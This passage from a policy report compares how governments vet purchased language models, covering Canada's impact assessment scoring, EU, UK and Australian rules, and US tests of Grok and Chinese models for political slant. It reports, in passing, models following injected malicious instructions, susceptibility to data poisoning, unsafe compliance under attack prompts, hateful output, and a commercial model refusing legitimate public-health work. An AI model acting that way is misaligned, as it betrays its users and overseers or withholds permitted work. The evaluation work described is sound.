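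A developer bringing such a challenge might first have to persuade a court that a model's answers are speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to accept that in 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. A retaliation claim could avoid the question if officials had punished a company for its executives' public statements, which are plainly speech. Proving the motive would still be difficult where the contract allows suspension at any time and the government does not share its test results.

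## How do other governments vet the models they buy?

Governments outside the United States mostly vet how an agency uses a model and seldom examine the model itself. Canada, the UK, Australia and the European Union all focus on decisions that affect particular people or businesses, so an assistant that drafts policy briefings often gets little or no scrutiny.

| Instrument | Binding? | What gets examined |
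|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes | The decision a system makes or supports |
| EU AI Act, duties on public users | From December 2027 | A high-risk use and the people it affects |
| EU AI Act, duties on model developers | Since August 2025 | The model, through the developer's own documents |
| EU model contract clauses | No | Whatever the buyer writes into the annexes |
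| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Yes, for central government | A tool's role in a decision, as the agency describes it |
| Australia's policy on government AI use | Yes, with the last duties starting in December 2026 | The use |
| Australia's AI contract template | No | The underlying model's origin, owner and data location |

### Canada scores the decision

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian departments to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. It covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. About 97 federal institutions must follow it, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The tax agency,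 the armed forces and national security systems are exempt.

A department has to assess a model that summarises a benefit claimant's file, even when the summary goes to an officer who decides the claim. The department could use the same model to summarise research on work requirements without assessing it, because the guide puts research, programme evaluation and drafting outside the directive. The guide suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily when a system supports policy decisions.

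The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points deducts 15 percent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, from I (up to 25 percent) to IV (above 75 percent).

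Suppose a department buys a language model to summarise claimants' files and scores it as follows.

| Risk area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | 26 | 52 |
| Data | 26 | 55 |
| Total | 88 | 169 |

The raw score is 88 / 169, or 52 percent, which is level III (high impact). If the department has 62 mitigation points, or 80.5 percent of the maximum, it qualifies for the 15 percent deduction. Its score then falls to 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, or 44 percent, which is level II (moderate impact). With 61 points, or 79.2 percent, it would get no deduction and stay at level III. A single point for something such as consulting users or keeping an audit trail could therefore change which safeguards the department needs. Projects at levels II to IV must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's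 *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and higher levels require more human involvement.

The system and algorithm questions account for only 32 of the 169 points. They cover who developed the system, whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns as people use it and how it treats protected characteristics such as race. They don't cover political slant. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so on a risk question, a vendor's refusal to explain its model can lower the score.

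Departments must update the assessment when a system's functions or scope change, but the scope guide exempts retraining that doesn't significantly affect the system's analytical capabilities. Graham and colleagues changed GPT-4.1's political leanings with little effect on its maths scores, so a department could reasonably treat a similar update as exempt.

Publication is the strongest part of the Canadian system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage employment insurance work runs to 20 pages. The tool's raw score of 30 under an earlier version of the questionnaire put it at level I, so the department needed no peer review and didn't have to notify claimants. Outsiders can read and dispute the answers, which they can't do with a US inventory entry that consists of a "Y" and a product name.

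### What the EU requires of agencies and developers

The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on organisations that use AI systems, called deployers, as well as on those that develop them. Its strictest rules for deployers cover high-risk uses, including hiring, policing, border control, decisions on public benefits and helping judges interpret the law. A public body using a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep its logs and register its use in an EU database.

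Before first using most of these systems, a public body will also have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. A benefits office, for example, would describe how it plans to use the model, for how long and how often, and which groups the model is likely to affect. It would also describe the possible harms, the human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong. It would then send the results to a national regulator. The office can rely on the supplier's information about the model, and the Act doesn't require it to run its own tests.

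No agency has had to do this yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Evidence on how well agencies comply is therefore at least a year away.

Policy briefings are not on the high-risk list. The list includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, but a ministry's drafting assistant isn't intended for that, even if its summaries favour one party's policies.

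The Act regulates the model itself through separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, including how they selected the data and, where applicable, how they looked for bias. They must also publish a summary of the training content and give technical information to companies that build products on the model. Regulators can request the full documentation, but a ministry that buys a finished assistant has no general right to see it and would have to negotiate for access.

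Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks, and defines it to include distorting the beliefs of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers. This is the closest EU rules come to addressing slanted advice to officials. However, the code mainly covers models that are unusually good at persuading or deceiving people, and a model without that skill could still leave the lost payments out of a two-page summary.

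### Contract clauses with blank annexes

European agencies can also vet a model through the contract. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published template contract clauses in September 2023 and updated them in March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary. The clauses are voluntary. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is marked as a working document that doesn't represent the Commission's official position.

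Sanchez-Graells argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses will disappoint buyers who hoped for ready-made terms. He calls the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "an empty shell" because it leaves all the substantive requirements to two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank.

A skilled buyer could use the template's blank annex to require a paired-prompt test, but such a buyer has little need for a template. Agencies that rely on it may leave the annex empty.

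### Britain publishes records

The UK's main instrument is a public register. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body fills in a template describing an algorithmic tool, and the government posts the record online. The first part is a short explanation for the general public, and the second gives details such as who is responsible for the tool and which supplier was involved. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) estimates that writing a record takes three to five hours once the team has the information.

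The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions with "direct or indirect public effect". The word "indirect" makes the standard broader than Canada's directive. A briefing assistant that influenced a minister's choice of policy could arguably qualify, though the examples in the guidance are a tool that scores people for benefits and a council chatbot.

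Public bodies publish a record when they pilot or deploy a tool, which can be after they have bought it. The record also depends on the supplier's cooperation. If a supplier is reluctant, the guidance advises officials to explain that the questions are too general to expose its intellectual property, but it gives them no power to demand an answer. Officials can also complete the form without testing the tool's political balance.

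Publication was slow until the government made the standard mandatory for central departments. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the government had met its target of publishing a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by that March. The target didn't cover the public bodies attached to departments or tools that nobody had identified. In March 2026 officials evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, which is a separate question from whether the records are complete, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*.

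British buyers also have the UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, first published in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. The guidelines list ten considerations, starting with fitting the purchase into a wider strategy for adopting AI, and they warn against black-box algorithms and dependence on one vendor. Taken literally, the warning about black boxes would rule out nearly every commercial language model, so it does little to help a buyer choose between them.

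### Australia approves the model's origin

Australia's government revised its AI policy after the first version produced uneven results. The new version took effect on 15 December 2025, but its first duties start on 15 June 2026 and the rest in December 2026, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets the government's technology policy. The policy binds most departments and agencies, but not the defence portfolio or the intelligence services.

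An Australian government agency must check each new use of AI against a list of criteria. A use is in scope if, for example, it could cause more than insignificant harm, would materially influence administrative decisions, or involves personal or security-classified information. The last criterion could cover a policy assistant that reads classified briefings, which Canada's directive would probably not cover. For a general-purpose product such as Microsoft Copilot, the Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies either assess each use separately or treat the whole product as one use at its highest level of risk.

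Australian agencies must finish an impact assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before deploying AI for any use that is in scope, and must review high-risk uses at least once a year. They have until 30 April 2027 to work through their existing uses, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. They should also monitor vendors' changes, and "could" ask for information about updates through the contract. The assessment tool, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released with new purchasing guidance, measures a use against Australia's AI ethics principles. These include fairness and transparency, but none deals specifically with political slant.

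Australia's voluntary contract template comes closest to vetting a purchased model. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, a seller may use only an underlying model that the buyer has specified or approved in writing. The model must meet the buyer's stated requirements, including those for its country of origin, its ownership and where it stores and processes data. The seller needs written approval before making any change that would cause the model to fail those requirements. The seller must also give the buyer a "circuit breaker" that stops the system immediately.

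The approval rule would catch a seller that switched from an American model to a Chinese one, but not an update that made the same American model more right-wing on welfare policy, unless the buyer had included political balance in its requirements. The template's testing provisions are optional.

One optional fairness term requires that the system not "undermine public confidence in the government". An agency should think carefully before including it, because a vendor could comply by making its model reluctant to criticise government policy, which would favour whoever is in office.

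Evidence on compliance comes from an older duty, in force since February 2025, which requires agencies to publish statements explaining how they use AI. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, searched for these statements six months after the deadline and found 110. They found none for another 30 bodies that might have been covered. The Digital Transformation Agency considers those 30 out of scope, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). At the time of the search, there was no public list of which bodies were covered.

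Many of the statements revealed little. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the official standard without adding substance, 14 didn't mention human oversight, and five left it unclear whether the body used AI. Another 14 said the body didn't use it. The policy sets no penalty for failing to comply, and Weatherall and colleagues doubt a court would enforce it. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also found wide variation and gaps between the policy's intent and its implementation.

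A related review of 23 agencies by Australia's information commissioner in October 2025 found that none had published guidelines or policies on its use of automated decisions, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require agencies to disclose some of this information by describing automated decision-making in their privacy policies. The government has scrapped an advisory body that it had promised would help agencies with AI, according to Region (2026).

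### US states buy on standard terms

US states also set purchasing conditions. Under California's 2024 guidelines on buying generative AI, bidders must disclose any generative AI in what they offer, and the buying department's chief information officer must assess the risk. A 2023 Connecticut law requires the state to check its agencies' AI systems for unlawful discrimination. That check could show that a model treats applicants unequally, but it isn't designed to detect a slanted policy summary.

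States' contracts contain little on either problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classifies 77 percent of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3 percent address transparency and 2.4 percent address fairness and accountability. A short clause can be strong, so these shares don't measure how well the contracts protect anyone. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an omission can have effects for years.

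States often share contracts. One state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and other governments then buy on those terms without a competition of their own. If the first state doesn't ask for political test results, the others may never think to ask. But if it writes a good testing clause, every government that uses the contract could benefit. The Federation recommends standard AI clauses, closer review of riskier purchases, and a vendor fact sheet as a condition of every award and renewal. It says San José and Colorado already review riskier purchases more closely.

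### Does anyone else ask about political slant?

None of the Canadian, British, Australian or EU instruments described here directly requires a vendor or agency to report a model's political slant. One likely reason is that these governments already require officials to be impartial. Australian law, for instance, requires the public service to be apolitical and to base its advice on the best available evidence. The contract template has a clause on complying with the public service's values, but those values describe how people should behave. To apply them to a model, an agency would need to define "apolitical" in a way it could measure.

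China does test models' political answers, although its aim is conformity. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". A national standard in force since November 2025 tells developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering political and other risks. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that the developer has marked for refusal. These rules apply to services offered to the public and are not conditions for government purchases.

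China shows that a government can make developers test for political content on a large scale, but its system also lets officials decide what counts as an acceptable answer. Canada and Australia don't give officials that power over vendors, but as a result they don't measure whether models are slanted.

### Why governments restrict Chinese models

Governments have restricted DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, mainly because of data security. In February 2025, Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said security agencies had advised that the products posed an unacceptable risk. The Czech government banned them from state administration in July 2025, citing the Chinese state's power to obtain data from companies. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that when US officials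 announced a federal ban in October 2026, they named servers in China and the possible exposure of sensitive data among "multiple threat vectors". DeepSeek said this overstretched the concept of national security.

Taiwan is a partial exception. When Premier Cho Jung-tai barred government departments from using DeepSeek in February 2025, he mentioned concerns about censorship as well as the risk of data reaching China.

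The two concerns call for different remedies. Anyone can download DeepSeek's main models. An agency that ran them on its own isolated computers would send nothing to China, which removes most of the data risk. But the models would still refuse questions and omit information on subjects that the Chinese government censors. A rule that covered only DeepSeek's app and website would not address this, nor would a security review that checked only where data goes.

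The Australian template covers not only the DeepSeek app but any DeepSeek product in the supply chain behind a service, so an integrator couldn't use one even where the buyer wouldn't see it. But DeepSeek is the only AI developer it names. A buyer worried about other Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, has to add them to the list or exclude them through the country-of-origin requirement. The buyer should also specify whether "origin" means the company that sells the model or the one that first trained it, since a European firm can fine-tune Qwen and sell the result under its own name.

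## What have agencies tested before adopting a model?

At least two US government bodies test commercial language models and have publicly described their methods. The General Services Administration tests models that other agencies may buy, but its scores don't appear to be public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several Chinese models and compared them with American ones. It publishes scores, including one for how often a model repeats Chinese government narratives.

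### How GSA approves a model

Zach Whitman, chief AI officer of the General Services Administration (GSA), explained how the agency vets models in FedScoop's August 2025 article *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. An AI safety team runs a set of evaluations on models, and a safety board considers whether the results meet its standards. GSA approves models by "family", so the team planned to take Grok 3 and Grok 4 to the board together.

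The team tests a model with no system prompt, with a normal one, and with a "negative" one meant to attack it. Each test could reveal something different about slant. With no system prompt, the answers mostly reflect the developer's training. A normal prompt gives answers closer to those an official would see, and a negative one shows how far an integrator could push the model. If a model slanted 2 percent of its answers under a normal prompt and 45 percent under a negative one, an agency that wrote its own prompt might accept it. An agency buying through an integrator whose prompt it couldn't read would have more reason to worry.

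Approving a whole model family at once saves work, but it's a weak check on political slant because versions within a family can differ. Graham and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning copies of GPT-4.1 in opposite political directions.

Little is known about the questions GSA asks. Whitman mentioned performance, hate speech and resistance to attack. FedScoop also found a testing tool called ViolentUTF on GSA's public code page, with a guide that mentions toxicity and misinformation. GSA didn't answer when FedScoop asked whether it tests for misinformation.

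GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes a console on USAi, the agency's shared AI platform. The console records "bias metrics", and agencies can use it to run standard tests and compare models' answers side by side. The plan doesn't define bias, so it isn't clear whether the metrics cover political slant. Its specific commitments concern discrimination against people, which is a separate problem.

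Whitman also says that joint tests with NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency are in preparation and will cover bias, among other things. High-impact uses at GSA need an independent evaluation plan and real-world test results before deployment. The general chatbot, which staff use to draft documents and look up policy, is in a tier the document calls low-risk.

### What GSA tells its chatbots about politics

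GSA has suggested that federal workers instruct their chatbots to "remain neutral, factual, and nonpartisan at all times" and not to prefer particular political views, religions, companies or products, according to Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok on flagship AI*. Including companies is useful because the instructions then cover a vendor's commercial interests as well as its politics.

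Another instruction is to quickly redirect requests about "potentially controversial or polarizing topics." This suits a chatbot that helps staff with travel forms but works poorly in a policy office, where almost everything is controversial and an official who asks about work requirements needs the evidence. The instruction could also make a slanted model look balanced in a test, because the grader has nothing to mark down when the model changes the subject.

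Other agencies will probably rely more on GSA's testing as USAi grows. The platform was free when it opened in August 2025, but since September 2026 agencies have paid a platform fee plus usage costs. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, Bracken (2026) reports that Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, justifies the charges by saying that GSA handles the "boring work" of acquisition and testing, so that agencies can "just rapidly turn the key". Palmer also argues that AI advances too fast for lengthy trials to be worthwhile. Central testing saves dozens of agencies from repeating the same trial, but it can't cover each agency's own files, instructions and subjects. Every agency that relies on GSA's tests will also miss any slant they fail to detect.

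### Grok's early reviews and the Pentagon contract

The adoption of Grok is the best-documented US government decision about a model whose politics were in dispute. Much of what is known about the internal reviews comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed people familiar with the reviews.

The National Security Agency carried out a classified review of language models in November 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that the agency found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with other models, including Claude, and that this deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also declined to pursue Grok. Officials were concerned that its guardrails were weak, that xAI hadn't done enough to find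 flaws by attacking its own model, and that they couldn't easily trace the sources of its training data. The last concern bears directly on slant, because an auditor can't search training data if nobody can establish where it came from.

In July 2025, under the Trump administration, the Pentagon's AI office awarded xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security missions, according to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The awards came about a week after xAI's Grok made antisemitic posts on X. They did not yet put Grok on the department's general chatbot platform, which didn't exist until December.

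### GSA's 42-cent offer

GSA was negotiating with xAI at the same time. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that the two met on 4 June 2025 and that a reseller posted an xAI service agreement containing the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". In August, Whitman still described the evaluation of Grok 3 and 4 as unfinished. The commercial paperwork therefore seems to have progressed faster than the safety tests.

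GSA made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, but an expected deal with xAI did not appear alongside them. FedScoop cited a Wired report that Grok's July posts were the reason. GSA said it was applying the same due diligence to every company, and that a model's absence was not "a final determination". House Democrats wrote to GSA with concerns including whether the work would boost the businesses of Musk, a former Trump adviser, and whether it was consistent with federal cybersecurity programmes.

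In September 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could buy Grok 4 for 42 cents until March 2027. An official told FedScoop that the safety team had first tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for "systemic biases", tried to reproduce the July faults and looked for their cause. The office of GSA's chief data officer then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 if they followed the safety team's guidelines.

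That clearance is weaker evidence because the people who ran the tests were not fully independent of those who judged the results. Data scientists from the chief data officer's office had helped with the analysis, and Whitman was both chief data officer and chief AI officer. The clearance is also weaker because GSA didn't explain what it meant by systemic biases or what score would have failed. The New York Times had measured the political effect of Grok's prompts with only 41 questions, so a similar check would have taken GSA very little effort.

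GSA still didn't offer Grok on USAi, and Fast Company reported that the reason was continuing safety tests. An agency could therefore buy Grok for less than a dollar while GSA kept it off the platform it had built for trying out models. A small agency without its own testers might reasonably have taken the offer as a sign that GSA had finished testing the model.

### Objections from Public Citizen

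In October 2025, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other organisations asked OMB to suspend federal use of Grok. J.B. Branch, who works on technology at Public Citizen, made the case in the essay *The US Government’s Use of Elon Musk’s Grok AI Undermines Its Own* (Branch, 2025). He argued that Grok's record of antisemitic and false answers broke the president's order on truth-seeking and neutrality. He also reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had agreed in Senate testimony that such answers were the type of behaviour the order sought to avoid. Branch wanted the government to publish its test results and state whether anyone had formally evaluated Grok against the order.

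The legal part of this argument was weaker in October than it would have been after December 2025, when OMB issued its instructions on the order. Also, the worst answers came from the public bot on X, which had its own prompts and code, while GSA ran models through commercial cloud services. But the request for the test results was good, because publishing them would have shown whether the version agencies were buying had the same faults.

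Grok then produced sexualised images of women and children, which led to investigations in several countries and US states. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch argued that agencies already had the power to suspend a model when new evidence undermined their earlier risk assessments, and that a suspension wouldn't presuppose wrongdoing. He answered the objection that every language model has flaws by saying that other models' risks don't excuse Grok's failures. That reply works for illegal images, where there is a clear line, but less well for political slant, because all the leading models show some on at least one test and an agency has to compare them to choose one.

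### The internal report and the Pentagon's decision

By early 2026, GSA's testers had written a report critical of Grok. The Wall Street Journal quoted its finding that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". "Unguarded" probably refers to tests without a protective system prompt. If so, the finding suggests that a careless or hostile integrator could get Grok to comply with unsafe requests, but it doesn't show how Grok behaves under an agency's own careful instructions.

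People who had reviewed Grok in government also told The Wall Street Journal that recent tests found it more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, the corruption of a model's data with biased or false material. This was the closest any reported government test came to checking for political tuning. Some officials thought Grok's pliability was useful because the model was good at imitating an adversary in war games.

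The GSA team circulated its report to top agency officials. Officials were still told to put xAI's logo on USAi, although the platform offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency evaluates models rigorously, had "followed established procedures" with xAI and was determined to stay on schedule.

The Pentagon's responsible-AI team had sent memos to superiors questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. The team's head, Matthew Johnson, left in early 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. Johnson pointed to a post in which he praised his staff and described "impossible situations". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department was excited to have xAI on board and would deploy Grok on GenAI.mil "in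 the very near future". Musk and xAI didn't respond to the newspaper.

The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both had cleared Impact Level 5, the department's standard for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. It covers how securely a service stores and processes data, so clearing it is not evidence about a model's slant. There has been no public report since early 2026 that GSA has added Grok to USAi, and the 42-cent offer for Grok still has several months to run.

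### How CAISI measures Chinese government narratives

CAISI began its work on Chinese models with DeepSeek. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and downloadable gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes the question set as "politically sensitive".

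A fourfold difference can still involve small numbers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. If the fourfold ratio held for that model alone, the American models would have matched them in about 1 percent of English answers and 3 percent of Chinese ones.

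In December 2025, CAISI published a fuller definition of its "CCP alignment score" with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The score is the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question from the test set. For example, if a model agrees with two of the five talking points for one question and none of the four for another, its answers score 40 and 0 percent, and the average is 20 percent.

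CAISI found that Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. An agency that tested it only in English would have underestimated the problem for colleagues who worked in Chinese. CAISI had added questions and talking points since its DeepSeek report, so these scores can't be compared with the scores in that report.

The score counts the talking points a model repeats, so it could miss what the model leaves out. For example, a history of 1989 that omitted the killings around Tiananmen Square might agree with few of the listed talking points. CAISI calls the result a measure of censorship, but censorship is broader than the definition CAISI gives.

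The DeepSeek evaluation also found a security weakness that could let outsiders bias a model's answers. AI agents running on the company's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. An assistant that reads web pages for an official could encounter such instructions in a page written to influence it.

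CAISI has published at least three evaluations of Chinese models since then, and none of them reports a narrative score.

| Model tested | Published | What CAISI measured | Narrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, security, narratives | Four times the American models' |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, narratives | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
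| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, security, safeguards | None |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | None |

CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release. An integrator would now be tempted to build on these models, but the government has published less about their politics than about the politics of their weaker predecessors. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

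A private evaluator, Vals AI, has filled some of the gap. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages, and varied what the models were told about who was asking. The study scored answers from −1 to +1, counting an answer as leaning towards China if, for example, it agreed with official positions or favoured government authority. The results were mixed, and at least one Chinese model did not always repeat the party line. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and described the violations as extensively documented.

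### Has CAISI tested American models the same way?

CAISI has run the narrative test on a few American models, but only for comparison with Chinese ones. Both published comparisons include GPT-5, and the first also includes GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Neither includes Grok or Gemini, although the Pentagon offers both to its staff.

The test also covers only one government's narratives. CAISI doesn't appear to have published any measure of whether a model favours an American party, the sitting administration or its own developer. This is partly because of its mandate, which includes evaluating advanced Chinese models, under the president's AI Action Plan, and looking for foreign influence. A federal office that scored American companies' models on domestic politics would also raise the same concern as GSA's right to test for ideological content, because the office's leaders answer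 to an elected president.

Still, evaluators could easily adapt CAISI's method. They could list misleading talking points from each American party, or from a vendor's public lobbying, and count how many a model repeats. People with different politics would have to agree on the list, which is harder than agreeing on a list of Chinese government claims.

There is also evidence that American models can apply foreign speech restrictions. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gave ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI identical political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws. Fortune (2026) reports that the American models sometimes behaved as though those countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere. An agency that screened only Chinese models for this problem would miss it in American ones.

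### How much the results counted

Test results and public failures delayed Grok and limited where officials could use it, but they didn't keep it out of government. The National Security Agency's review discouraged only some parts of the Pentagon from using it. GSA signed its deal about two months late, and its testers' doubts kept Grok off one platform, but the 42-cent offer stayed in place.

The Pentagon may have had better reasons for adopting Grok than the public record shows. xAI could have fixed faults or supplied a newer version in the six months between the reports of GSA's findings and Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil. If the Pentagon tested Grok again, it hasn't published the results. Other considerations clearly mattered too. xAI had agreed to let the military use its model for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do, and a Pentagon official told Vincent that the department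 wanted to avoid depending on one vendor. Quality is a less likely explanation. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told The Wall Street Journal that he didn't believe Grok was Claude's peer in all the capabilities that mattered to the department.

The tests of DeepSeek supported the decision to ban it, so it's hard to tell whether they had any influence. Many federal agencies had banned DeepSeek by August 2025, before CAISI published anything about it. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January, but the results went unreleased for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. When the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". When officials announced the federal ban in October 2026, they cited data security,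 which an agency can assess without prompting the model.

The government did not announce beforehand in either case what result would rule a model out. Without that threshold, officials can reject a model over a bad score if they distrust the vendor, but call for further monitoring if they want the vendor's model. CAISI took one precaution against this with DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to its benchmarks in advance, so that nobody could pick them to suit the result. A purchasing agency could also write down, before it tests, the score at which it will refuse a model and who may waive that rule.

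## Who controls the model after the contract is signed?

An agency can buy a model that scored well in vetting and get different answers from it a month later. The vendor can usually still release new versions, retire old ones, rewrite system prompts and filters, change its usage rules, and suspend or withdraw the model. Governments also have powers over vendors. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed who sets the limits on a model's use, and federal courts issued two rulings, one in favor of each side.

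### What a vendor can still change

The largest change to a model is a new version. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic can't update Claude as it would ordinary software, so it trains a new model that completely replaces the old one. An agency's test results for the old model then describe a product its staff no longer use.

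Vendors can change system prompts and filters quickly, as the Grok incident of May 2025 showed. Restrictions designed for the general public can also hinder an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and partner companies to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A filter that blocked one side of a policy question would need a similar fix, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

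An agency that buys a commercial model promises to follow the vendor's usage policy. Testing the model's answers won't reveal the limits in that policy, so the agency has to read it and check whether the vendor can change it during the contract.

Sometimes a government forces a vendor to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The order arrived on a Friday afternoon and covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026). A ministry in London or Tokyo that relied on either model would have needed a substitute by Monday.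 The Small Wars Journal article summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power of this kind but no coherent legal framework for using it.

### Why an update voids an earlier test

Suppose an agency runs 400 paired prompts in March and finds 32 uneven pairs, a score of 92 percent. The vendor replaces the model in June. The agency runs the test again and finds 48 uneven pairs, or 88 percent. The number of uneven pairs has risen by half, but the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is:

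1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.041

The score fell by 4 points, give or take 4.1, so the agency can't rule out chance by comparing the totals.

The government can learn more if it used the same 400 pairs both times and kept the March results. Suppose 22 pairs went from even to uneven and 6 went the other way. If the update had made no difference, the 28 changes would split about equally. Chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 6, in either direction, only about four times in a thousand.

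The agency therefore needs to keep its prompts, the March answers and their grades. It also has to use the same grader, because a vendor may update the grading model too, and a stricter grader would make an unchanged assistant look worse. If the old grader is no longer available, the agency can have the new one regrade the March answers.

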